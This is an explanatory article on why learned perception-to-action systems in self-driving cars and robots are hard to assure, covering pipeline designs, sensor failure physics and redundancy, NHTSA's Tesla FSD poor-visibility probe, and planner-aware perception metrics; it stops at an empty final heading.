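# Why robots and self-driving vehicles that turn perception into action are hard to assure

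## From sensor data to movement: how the systems are built

In self-driving cars, delivery robots and robot arms, cameras and other sensors produce a stream of numbers, software uses them to work out what is nearby and what to do about it, and motors or brakes carry out the result. Engineers once wrote nearly all of this software by hand. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting millions or billions of numerical parameters to examples, now do a growing share of the work, and in some products almost all of it. Assurance, the engineering discipline of establishing justified confidence that a machine will behave acceptably, is hard for these machines, and a good part of the reason is how developers build them.

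### One moment at a crossing

A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian crossing, and a woman on the pavement is walking towards the kerb. In the classical design, called the modular pipeline, a series of separate programs determines how the car responds. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives their usual order as sensing, localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control.

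Cameras record images, lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Wheel sensors, inertial sensors and a satellite receiver measure the car's own motion. The localisation program compares all these readings with a stored map to find the car's position, so the software has the location of the crossing before its painted markings come into view.

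Perception turns sensor data into an estimate of what is around the car. A detector takes the current images and lidar points and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label, a position, a size and a confidence score. For example, one box might be labelled "pedestrian", 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, with a confidence of 0.93. Each list covers a single instant, so a tracker matches boxes across successive instants to estimate movement. If the pedestrian's box is 14 centimetres further left a tenth of a second later, the tracker treats the two boxes as one person walking towards the road at 1.4 metres per second.

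The prediction program takes these tracks and the map and outputs where each road user may go over the next several seconds, often as a few possible paths with probabilities, such as a pedestrian crossing or waiting. The planner uses these forecasts and the route to choose a path or manoeuvre, and produces a trajectory for the car, such as slowing steadily to a halt two metres short of the crossing. The controller converts that trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle, and corrects them when the measured speed differs from the planned speed because the road slopes or is wet.

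Each program works only with what the one before it passes on. If the detector leaves the woman off its list, the planner plans for an empty crossing. The list also makes such faults easier to fix, because an engineer can see in the log that the detector missed her and replace it without rebuilding everything else. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, argues that these interfaces are also a weakness, because a perception module may do well on detection metrics that have little to do with planning, and a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. Nebot and Berrio Perez add the problem of the "long tail", the practically endless supply of rare traffic situations, because engineers cannot write a rule for each one.

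### One network in place of many programs

An end-to-end model is one trained network that goes from sensor data to a path or to commands. During training, the error in the final output adjusts every layer of the network, including those that process raw images, so the internal representation can take whatever form helps the driving and need not include a list of pedestrians. NVIDIA showed in 2016 that a network could steer from camera images alone, though only in simple highway scenes. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the scale changed in the 2020s, when developers began to train on millions of hours of driving from large fleets. Whether the resulting systems are safer than modular ones, or only harder to inspect, is still disputed.

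Some robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which is a kind of policy. A policy is any rule, usually a learned network, that maps observations to actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts that modern VLA models share. When someone tells a robot to put a cup on a shelf, a visual encoder turns the camera images into lists of numbers. A large language model combines these with the instruction and, in many systems, with the current positions of the robot's joints. An action decoder then turns the result into commands for the arm.

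Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the first model to be called a vision-language-action model. Lee (2026) describes how it worked in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Google's software sent the model an image and asked what the robot should do next. The model output eight numbers, including the gripper's target position, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the process repeated, perhaps dozens of times for one task.

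The policy usually outputs a position, which the joint servo converts into force. The servo is a fast conventional controller that sets motor torque from the difference between the joint's actual and commanded positions. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, point out that a servo cannot distinguish intended contact from an obstacle. If the policy misjudges the height of the shelf by a centimetre and commands the cup to a point inside the board, the servo presses the cup against the wood until something gives way or a limit trips.

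### Training by imitation

Most of these policies begin with imitation learning: people do the task, and training adjusts the network until its outputs resemble theirs. Li and colleagues give the standard objective, a loss to minimise, which for $N$ recorded demonstrations comes to:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\log p_\theta\big(u_{i,k} \mid h_{i,k},\, c_i\big)$$

Demonstration $i$ has $K_i$ steps and comes with the instruction $c_i$. The term $h_{i,k}$ is everything the sensors recorded up to step $k$, and $u_{i,k}$ is the action the human took at that step. The policy with parameters $\theta$ gives that action the probability $p_\theta$, and the loss falls as the probability rises. The formula has no term for outcomes such as broken cups or injured pedestrians, which affect the result only because the people who gave the demonstrations mostly avoided them.

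Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect. For RT-2, Lee writes, Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had workers operate them remotely for 17 months, recording more than 130,000 tasks. Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection, combines about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Car makers can collect demonstrations more easily because their customers produce them in everyday driving.

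Developers increasingly go beyond copying. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second phase of training for driving models, in which reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) favours wide safety margins and smooth driving in rare situations, many of them simulated. The training objective then includes safety, but only as far as someone has managed to express it in the reward, and they say that reward design and the simulator's realism limit the gain. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues train a robot model on failed attempts as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes, so that an operator can later ask the model for a high-quality attempt.

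### Timing, action chunks and the loop

A spinning lidar usually completes ten or twenty turns a second, and vehicle cameras deliver images at similar or somewhat higher rates. Robot policies typically issue 5 to 50 targets a second, according to Zhang and Deng, while the joint servo that follows those targets runs at up to 1,000 cycles a second. A large VLA model can be too slow for this schedule, because one pass through the network takes 50 to 300 milliseconds and a servo that receives 50 targets a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds.

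The common remedy is the action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that a policy outputs together and then carries out. *What Makes a VLA Reactive* (2026) credits an earlier system, Action Chunking with Transformers, with popularising the idea. In a worked example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the model predicts ten actions, the robot executes five, and a newly computed chunk replaces the rest. At ten actions a second, those five take half a second, during which new camera images do not affect the arm. If somebody moves the cup in that time, the arm keeps reaching for the cup's old position. Executing fewer actions per chunk shortens the gap but requires more computing and creates more joins between separately generated chunks.

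Another remedy is to stack networks that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot in which a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a third handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Computing time matters in cars too, because a car moving at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres during a 100-millisecond delay.

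Timing matters because these systems run in a loop, where each action changes the next observation. A steering command moves the camera, so if the car drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the next image is taken from 20 centimetres nearer the kerb and the next decision starts from there. If the gripper nudges the cup while reaching for it, the robot has to grasp a cup in a new place. Other people also react to what the system does, and the woman at the crossing may step out because the car has slowed. When a program labels a set of photographs, by contrast, its answers don't affect which photograph comes next. Small errors in a loop can cancel or accumulate, and a score on recorded images doesn't show which will happen.

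### Systems in use at the end of 2026

Waymo, one of the large developers, uses a hybrid design that keeps much of the modular pipeline. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical features. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, runs alongside it to handle rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle in an otherwise clear road. A decoder takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Developers can train the whole chain together and still check the explicit objects. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) presents the same arrangement. In *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding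 AI that the object-level part is fast because "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the best-known end-to-end system. Version 12, from 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network running from camera input to vehicle controls. Nebot and Berrio Perez trace the design through to version 14. The contrast with Waymo is easy to exaggerate, since Understanding AI finds that Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, describe their systems in terms similar to Waymo's.

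In robotics, the VLA model has become the usual choice for general-purpose machines. Google DeepMind announced its current model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). According to its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page, the company pairs the model with a separate reasoning model that plans multi-step tasks. The model's July predecessor performed a task much like the cup task. Asked to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf, a humanoid called Apollo 2 walked to the table, picked up the can and placed it in the bin (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Figure has moved on to Helix 2.5, which its chief executive announced in September (Adcock, 2026).

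In October, Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, began offering its latest models to outside robot builders over the internet. Customers upload their own data, adapt a model and run it on hosted servers. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lists rapid updates to the underlying models as one benefit. For anyone who has to vouch for the finished robot, this arrangement also has a drawback, because the part that chooses the robot's movements belongs to another firm.

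### Who is watching, and where

What a developer has to show depends on whether a human supervises the system, as well as on the design of the network. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it. This is Level 2 on the scale published by the engineering body SAE International. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task without a human watching. A robotaxi confined to certain areas is an ADS at Level 4.

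The version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to the public is driver assistance. It can handle every turn and junction on the way to a destination, but the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over at once. In June 2025 Tesla also started a robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, using the same camera-only approach, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Much the same technology can therefore serve in both roles, but the evidence needed to show that it is safe is very different. The safety of driver assistance depends on the car and driver together, including whether the driver is still paying attention after an hour with nothing to do, whereas an automated driving system (ADS) has nobody ready to correct its errors.

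An ADS also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it has approval to operate. Waymo opened in Austin within a fixed boundary and widened it as local driving data came in. An ODD makes the problem smaller because the developer only has to show that the car is safe on these streets and at these speeds. General-purpose robots, by contrast, are meant to work across a wide range of conditions. To demonstrate Helix 2.5, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robot to work in them without any new training. Buyers want a robot that works in any kitchen, but the conditions it could meet there are very hard to list.

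### What there is to check

The confidence that assurance aims for must rest on reasons a sceptical outsider could examine. These reasons must exist before the machine enters service and still hold while it operates. Developers often set them out in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

A good test score is only one reason to believe that a system is safe. Suppose a detector finds 99% of the pedestrians in a set of test images. The 1% it misses might be scattered single frames, which the tracker can fill in, or every frame of one man in a dark coat. The score also doesn't show whether the planner would have braked, or whether next winter's streets will look like the test images, and it applies to only one version of the software. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe continual retraining on data from the fleet as normal practice. Each round of retraining produces a different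 network, and somebody has to show that the old evidence still applies to it.

Engineers who assure ordinary safety-critical software rely on a written specification. For example, a brake controller might be required to reach a given pressure within 150 milliseconds of the pedal passing a given point. A reviewer can trace that requirement to the lines of code that implement it, test every branch, and sometimes prove that no input will cause the code to violate it.

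This treatment does not work for "brake for pedestrians". Braking can be defined in physical units, but a trained detector learns "pedestrian" only from examples, which are parts of images labelled by human annotators. The network is needed largely because nobody has written a rule over pixel values that includes a woman pushing a bicycle, a man in a wheelchair and a child whose legs show beneath a parked van, but excludes the life-size figure in a bus advertisement.

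Reading the code does not help much either. The program that runs a network is fairly short, and it multiplies and adds in the same way whether the network detects pedestrians well or badly. How well the network detects them depends on its parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Figure reports that one learned controller in Helix 02 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The robot may well move better as a result, but a reviewer could, in principle, have compared the old code with a specification.

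In a modular pipeline, engineers can still specify and test what the planner must do about a box labelled "pedestrian", even if they cannot state in pixels when the box should appear. In an end-to-end model or a VLA model, examples define the actions as well as the objects. What counts as giving way, or as setting a cup down gently, depends on what the demonstrators did. Before testers can judge a particular movement, they must decide what the correct movement would have been.

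## How sensors fail and what a second kind of sensor adds

A car can brake for a pedestrian only if light or radio waves from that person reach its sensors and produce a usable signal. Cameras, lidar and radar measure different physical quantities, so they fail in different conditions, which is partly why Waymo uses all three. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and a US federal investigation into crashes of its cars in glare, fog and airborne dust has made them the best-documented example of what can go wrong with a single kind of sensor.

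### What each sensor measures

A camera pixel counts the photons that arrive from one direction during a short exposure. The image records fine detail and colour but not distance, so software has to infer distance. For example, a 1.2-metre child 30 metres away appears as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult 42.5 metres away. Software can use overlapping cameras, movement between frames and the point where the feet meet the road to help tell them apart.

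Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages $N$ varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. In daylight, a camera might count 10,000 photons from a patch of a pedestrian's coat, give or take 1%. Under a weak street lamp it might count 25, give or take 20%, and the difference between coat and road is lost in the noise. Low sun fills pixels to capacity, so they record the same maximum whatever is in front of them, and light scattering inside the lens washes out neighbouring pixels. A shorter exposure recovers detail in the bright areas but loses it in the dark ones. Raindrops on a lens blur part of the picture, and wipers clear only the cameras behind the windscreen.

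Fog and dust do their damage before the light reaches the lens. Contrast falls exponentially with distance:

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-3d/V}$$

Here $C_0$ is the object's contrast close up, $d$ is its distance, and $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. When visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps about 22% of her contrast.

Lidar emits its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, and it measures distance directly. A pulse takes 200 nanoseconds to travel 30 metres and back, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres. The most common problem is a weak return. Black cloth absorbs most of the pulse, a wet or polished surface deflects it, and glass lets it through. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so in the fog just described only about 5% of the normal signal returns from 50 metres, mixed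 with echoes from the droplets. Lidar is also coarser than a camera. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a distant person may produce only a handful of points. Lidar also can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet. The waves pass through fog and dust with little loss, though heavy rain weakens them more. Radar also measures relative speed directly, from the change in frequency of the echo, but its angular resolution is poor. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a 10-centimetre antenna produces a beam almost 4 metres wide at a range of 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. Such a radar cannot reliably separate a car stopped in the lane from one parked on the shoulder, and engineers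 have often made the software ignore stationary echoes so that cars do not brake for bridges and signs. Newer imaging radars narrow the beam by using many more antennas.

Many robot arms use a depth camera that projects an infrared pattern and computes distance from the way objects distort it. Glass and polished metal spoil the pattern, and the gripper often blocks the camera's view of an object just as the fingers close around it. A force sensor in the wrist works in any lighting, but if the arm is moving a cup toward a shelf, the sensor detects the shelf only once the cup has hit it.

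### Combining sensors that disagree

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector that lists the objects it finds, and another program merges the lists. In early fusion, one network takes raw or lightly processed data from all the sensors and produces a single list. Waymo's sensor fusion encoder is closer to early fusion.

In fog, a man might appear as a faint smear in the camera image and as three lidar points. With late fusion, separate detectors might each discard their signal as too weak to report, whereas early fusion gives one network both sets of data, so it can combine the evidence. Late fusion, however, makes faults easy to trace, as in other modular pipelines. Early fusion also needs the sensors' data to be closely aligned. At 50 km/h, a timing error of 50 milliseconds displaces one sensor's data by about 70 centimetres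 relative to another's. If the lidar worked perfectly throughout training, the network may also have learned to rely on it and may perform badly when it fails.

Disagreement about a quantity has a standard solution, which is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

If the camera software puts a pedestrian at 33 metres with a standard error $\sigma_1$ of 3 metres, and the lidar puts her at 30 metres with a standard error $\sigma_2$ of 0.1 metres, the combined estimate is 30.00 metres. The method depends on the stated errors being right. A dazzled camera makes the combined estimate worse if its software keeps reporting small errors.

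Disagreement about whether anything is there is harder to resolve, because the two answers can't be averaged. If the radar picks up a strong echo from a road that looks empty in the camera image, the car must either brake or carry on. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but also brakes for both sensors' false alarms, and needless hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash. Requiring both sensors to agree removes most false alarms, but the car then misses any obstacle that either sensor misses. Real systems weigh confidence, weather and recent history, which reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

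### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose that two sensors each miss an object once in 10,000 encounters, and that the car brakes if either detects it. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

or once in 100 million. Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's misses have a cause that also blinds the other. Reliability engineers call such an event a common-cause failure and write the shared fraction as $\beta$. With $p$ for each sensor's miss rate, the chance of a double miss becomes

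$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 \approx 10^{-6} + 10^{-8}$$

which is about once in a million. A shared cause behind one miss in a hundred has made the pair a hundred times worse, and almost all the remaining risk lies in the first term. Halving $\beta$ would nearly halve that risk. Making the independent misses rarer would barely change it.

This can happen without any single event disabling both sensors. If all the misses fall in the 1% of encounters that take place in fog, and each sensor misses once in 100 of those, the double-miss rate is $0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01$, again one in a million, even if the misses are independent within the fog. Calculating the double-miss rate requires knowing how often the second sensor misses when the first has missed, and an average miss rate doesn't provide that.

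A second kind of sensor helps because it can keep working in conditions that defeat the first. Sun glare can blind two identical cameras behind the same windscreen, but it does not blind a radar. A camera and a radar can still fail together if wet snow covers both, or if they share a power supply, a clock or the computer that runs the fusion software. Both detectors may also miss people lying on the road if human annotators never marked such people in the training data for either one. A van that hides a child from the cameras also hides her from the lidar.

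### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been examining how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs when its cameras' view is impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of this work, sets out the early findings. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The change came with a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras are no longer working well and warn the driver. This is a runtime monitor, a component that watches a system in operation and signals when that system should not be trusted.

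NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. The count later rose to nine, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints behind the next stage of the case. The agency relied on Tesla, on crash reports required by a federal order, and on the media. Much therefore depended on Tesla finding the relevant crashes in its own data, but Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

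In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before impact, or both. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A late alert is of little use because a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second. If the driver needs two seconds to look up, understand and brake, the car travels 56 metres before it begins to slow.

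The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three crashes or affected the other six.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is usually the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall, and it typically takes up to 18 months. In the opening document, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated detection system as well as the original and added six recent incidents for analysis. The alleged defect is only the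 failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver, not the absence of radar.

In July, NHTSA used its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to demand everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. Electrek, a persistent critic of FSD, is guessing from the title and admits that it does not know the contents.

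Some of the less conspicuous requests may prove more useful. NHTSA asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and how many correct and false detections the degradation software had made. It also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. A threshold set to avoid nuisance warnings can also suppress warnings that drivers need.

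Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us". The case still appeared to be open in early December 2026. It matters beyond driver assistance, because NHTSA had already written to Tesla in 2025 about the company's plan to build an automated driving system on the same technology. A robotaxi has no driver who might notice the fog when the system gives no alert.

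### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that a second sensor can make a car less safe. In messages that Electrek published, he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". This is plausible for an ordinary car radar, which may add little except false alarms if the camera image is sharp and the radar can only place an echo somewhere within a patch 4 metres wide. Extra data can hurt because no one has ideal fusion software, which would ignore the data whenever it was uninformative. Musk also conceded that vision with high-resolution radar "would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that imaging radar is now widely available. If so, his argument applies much less to a second kind of sensor in general than to poor radar.

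Tesla also argues from the scale of its data. In a post that NHTSA reproduces, the company says that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any scenario, "no matter how rare". Large numbers of examples help a network handle rare things that show up clearly in an image, such as a man carrying a mattress across the road, and can teach it to recognise fog and slow down. But they can't restore light that never reached the lens, and the labelling limits Tesla described to the regulator suggest that recording an event doesn't ensure that the company can find it later.

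Tesla said in April 2025 that a feature it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network works from raw pixel readings instead of a picture already processed for human eyes. That could recover detail lost in processing, but not detail lost in saturated pixels, and it would help much less with fog, which scatters light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the vehicles that have the feature.

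Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov gave the opposing view in August 2026. According to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, he holds that camera-only systems reach their safety limits well before the level needed to drive with nobody at the wheel. He points out that the three sensors measure different things. Waymo has an obvious interest in this view, and his argument from physics shows only that the extra sensors *can* fill gaps, not how often they do so on real roads.

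The dispute now extends to small animals at night, which are hard for any camera to detect. *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Musk cited "grey kittens" when explaining the night hours of Tesla's Austin robotaxis. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026) reports that a week later he promoted an update for detecting animals in the dark and gave Waymo's cars that name. Lidar doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid a cat, but Musk's taunt is little use for comparing the fleets without the number of miles each drove at night.

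### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Detection range in bad conditions would be a good start. In its eighth request, NHTSA asked Tesla for the maximum distance at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and it did not allow Tesla to postpone this answer. Those distances should be compared with stopping distance. A car at 100 km/h that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 78 metres to stop. If its cameras detect a stationary car in fog at only 60 metres, it must slow to about 86 km/h to be able to stop in time. A camera-only car can therefore be safe in fog if it estimates its own range correctly and slows down or stops in time. Radar or lidar might let it go faster, but the safety of the camera-only design depends heavily on detecting when the cameras' performance has degraded, and NHTSA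 is questioning how well Tesla's system does this.

A paired test would measure the benefit of a second sensor more directly. Engineers would drive cars with all three sensors through glare, fog and darkness, find the objects that the camera system missed, and count how many the radar or lidar caught. They would also count the false alarms that the extra sensor added. The first count would give the conditional miss rate needed for the redundancy arithmetic, and the second would test Musk's claim about noise. NHTSA has asked for similar evidence, namely any validation in poor visibility that Tesla did before and after it dropped radar in 2021. A before-and-after comparison is weaker than a paired one because the software changed too.

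The crash counts can't yet show how much a second kind of sensor helps. There were nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in fog or glare, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for those conditions. The agency's request for monthly mileage in each driving mode would help, but it doesn't ask for the miles to be broken down by visibility. Comparing Tesla's record with Waymo's wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the two also differ in their maps, their operating areas and whether a driver is supervising.

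Even good answers may not be made public. Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole of one earlier response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), so no public version exists. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought the same protection for marked material on eight reported incidents.

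## Which perception errors change what the machine does

Even with clean images and strong lidar returns, a detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there and puts real ones in the wrong place. Most of these mistakes don't change how the car moves, but a few could kill someone. The scores researchers usually publish for detectors count both kinds together.

### What a detection score counts

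To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. They accept a reported box as correct if it matches an annotated one closely enough, for example if the overlap is at least 70% of the space that the two boxes cover together. A reported box with no match is a false positive, and an annotated object with no match is a false negative, or miss. Two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all reported boxes}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all real objects}}$$

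If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the detector reports 95 boxes, 90 of them correct, its recall is 90% and its precision about 95%. Both depend on the confidence threshold for reporting a box. A lower threshold finds more people but produces more false positives. Average precision covers every threshold by measuring the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision, or mAP, averages that area over all classes, such as car, pedestrian and bicycle.

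The mAP calculation does not account for where the car is going. Suppose a car travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) fails to detect a car parked in a bay 80 metres away and a pedestrian crossing 20 metres ahead. Each counts as one miss in its class. Because mAP weights the classes equally, a miss lowers the score more if the test set contains few examples of that class, regardless of the danger. The car should drive the same way whether or not its software detects the parked car. But the pedestrian is already within the car's stopping distance, so the longer the software takes to detect her, the faster the car will be going when it hits her.

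### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed running a planner twice, once on the true objects and once on the detector's output, and measuring how far the two plans differ. They trained a neural network on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds. Its output is a probability for each 30-centimetre square of road. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

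$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{KL}\Big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\;\Big\|\;p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat{o})\Big)$$

where $o^*$ is the list of true objects up to time $t$, $\hat{o}$ is the detector's list, $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position $\Delta$ seconds later and $T$ is how far ahead the planner looks. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum P\log(P/Q)$, is zero when two distributions agree and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to what $P$ expects. If the planner gives a 90% chance of stopping when it has the pedestrian on its list and 5% when it doesn't, the divergence for that choice is about 2.4. If the parked car leaves the probabilities unchanged, missing it costs nothing.

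When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from the true list, PKL rose more for close and fast ones. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed, hardly changed. The researchers also showed people pairs of flawed detections that the two scores ranked differently, and 79% of 730 responses chose the one with the worse PKL as more dangerous. Some comments suggest that respondents misunderstood the task, and the survey measured opinions about danger rather than crashes.

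Faults in the planner also distort PKL scores. If the planner ignores pedestrians at the kerb, PKL does not penalise a detector for missing them. PKL also penalises a detector for changing the plan, even if the new plan is more cautious. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores of this type are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

### How well the scores predict driving

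In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) found that a planner-based score predicted collisions less well than average precision did. They ran 16 lidar detectors in the same driving software on 36 simulated routes with dense traffic, then correlated the detectors' scores with the driving results. For collisions, the correlation was 0.90 for average precision and 0.91 for NDS, but 0.77 for the planner-based score, which was the average distance between the plans made with true and detected objects. They did not test PKL. Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation to 0.96.

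These results suggest that detection scores are relevant to safety. But the 16 detectors came from only eight designs, each saved halfway through training and again at the end, so they probably differed more in quality than the finished products a company would choose between. All 16 also worked with the same planner, which received the lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator.

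Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a weaker correlation for mAP, 0.70, and 0.81 for NDS. The correlation for their own score was 0.93. This score rewards a predicted box that covers the whole object as seen from the car and lies no farther away than the real one, since a planner that underestimates the distance to a truck will brake early. They then trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, to put more weight on the near side of each object. On recorded drives, the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, although its NDS also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5.

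Averages over many scenes also hide what happens in single ones. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector at low and high resolution and scored the resulting driving decisions against the true scene. In one test with a braking controller, the sharper images changed the score in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across their data sets and planners, sharper images made the score worse in 34% to 62% of the cases where it changed. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the software wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and braked hard unnecessarily.

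Both findings can be true. A car with a much better detector will usually drive better over many routes, but a small gain in mAP is little help in predicting whether the car will brake correctly on a given street. Pham Cong and Ho scored one decision at a time. When they let a simulation continue for eight seconds, the outcome agreed with the single-step score in 57% of 70 cases, which is not distinguishable from chance.

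### What a second of delay costs

A box can be accurate and still arrive too late. A car travelling at speed $v$ that takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes at $a$ needs a distance

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is 9 metres plus 27, or about 36 metres. Now add a delay of $\tau$ seconds. The car uses up $v\tau$ metres of its braking distance before it begins to slow, and it reaches the point where it should have stopped at a speed of

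$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{2av\tau}$$

For one extra second this gives 14.7 metres per second, or about 33 mph. Because this speed grows with the square root of the delay, even a tenth of a second is enough for the car to arrive at 10 mph.

Latency is the time between a measurement and the output based on it. Ordinary detection benchmarks ignore it, because they compare each output with the image it came from, however long the detector took. If two cars approach each other, each at 40 mph, a bounding box that was perfect for an image taken 100 milliseconds ago is 3.6 metres off by the time the planner receives it.

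*Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) proposed a test that counts this error. At each instant, testers compare the software's most recent output with the world at that instant. Detectors lose points when the boxes they draw around objects are out of date or inaccurate, so the best score goes to a detector that balances speed and accuracy. The test also rewards software that forecasts where objects will have moved while it was computing. A detector that finishes just before the next image arrives can sometimes score higher by waiting, because restarting on the old image would keep it busy when the new one arrives. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the same kind of test to camera systems that estimate objects' positions in three dimensions.

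### Stale actions in a robot arm

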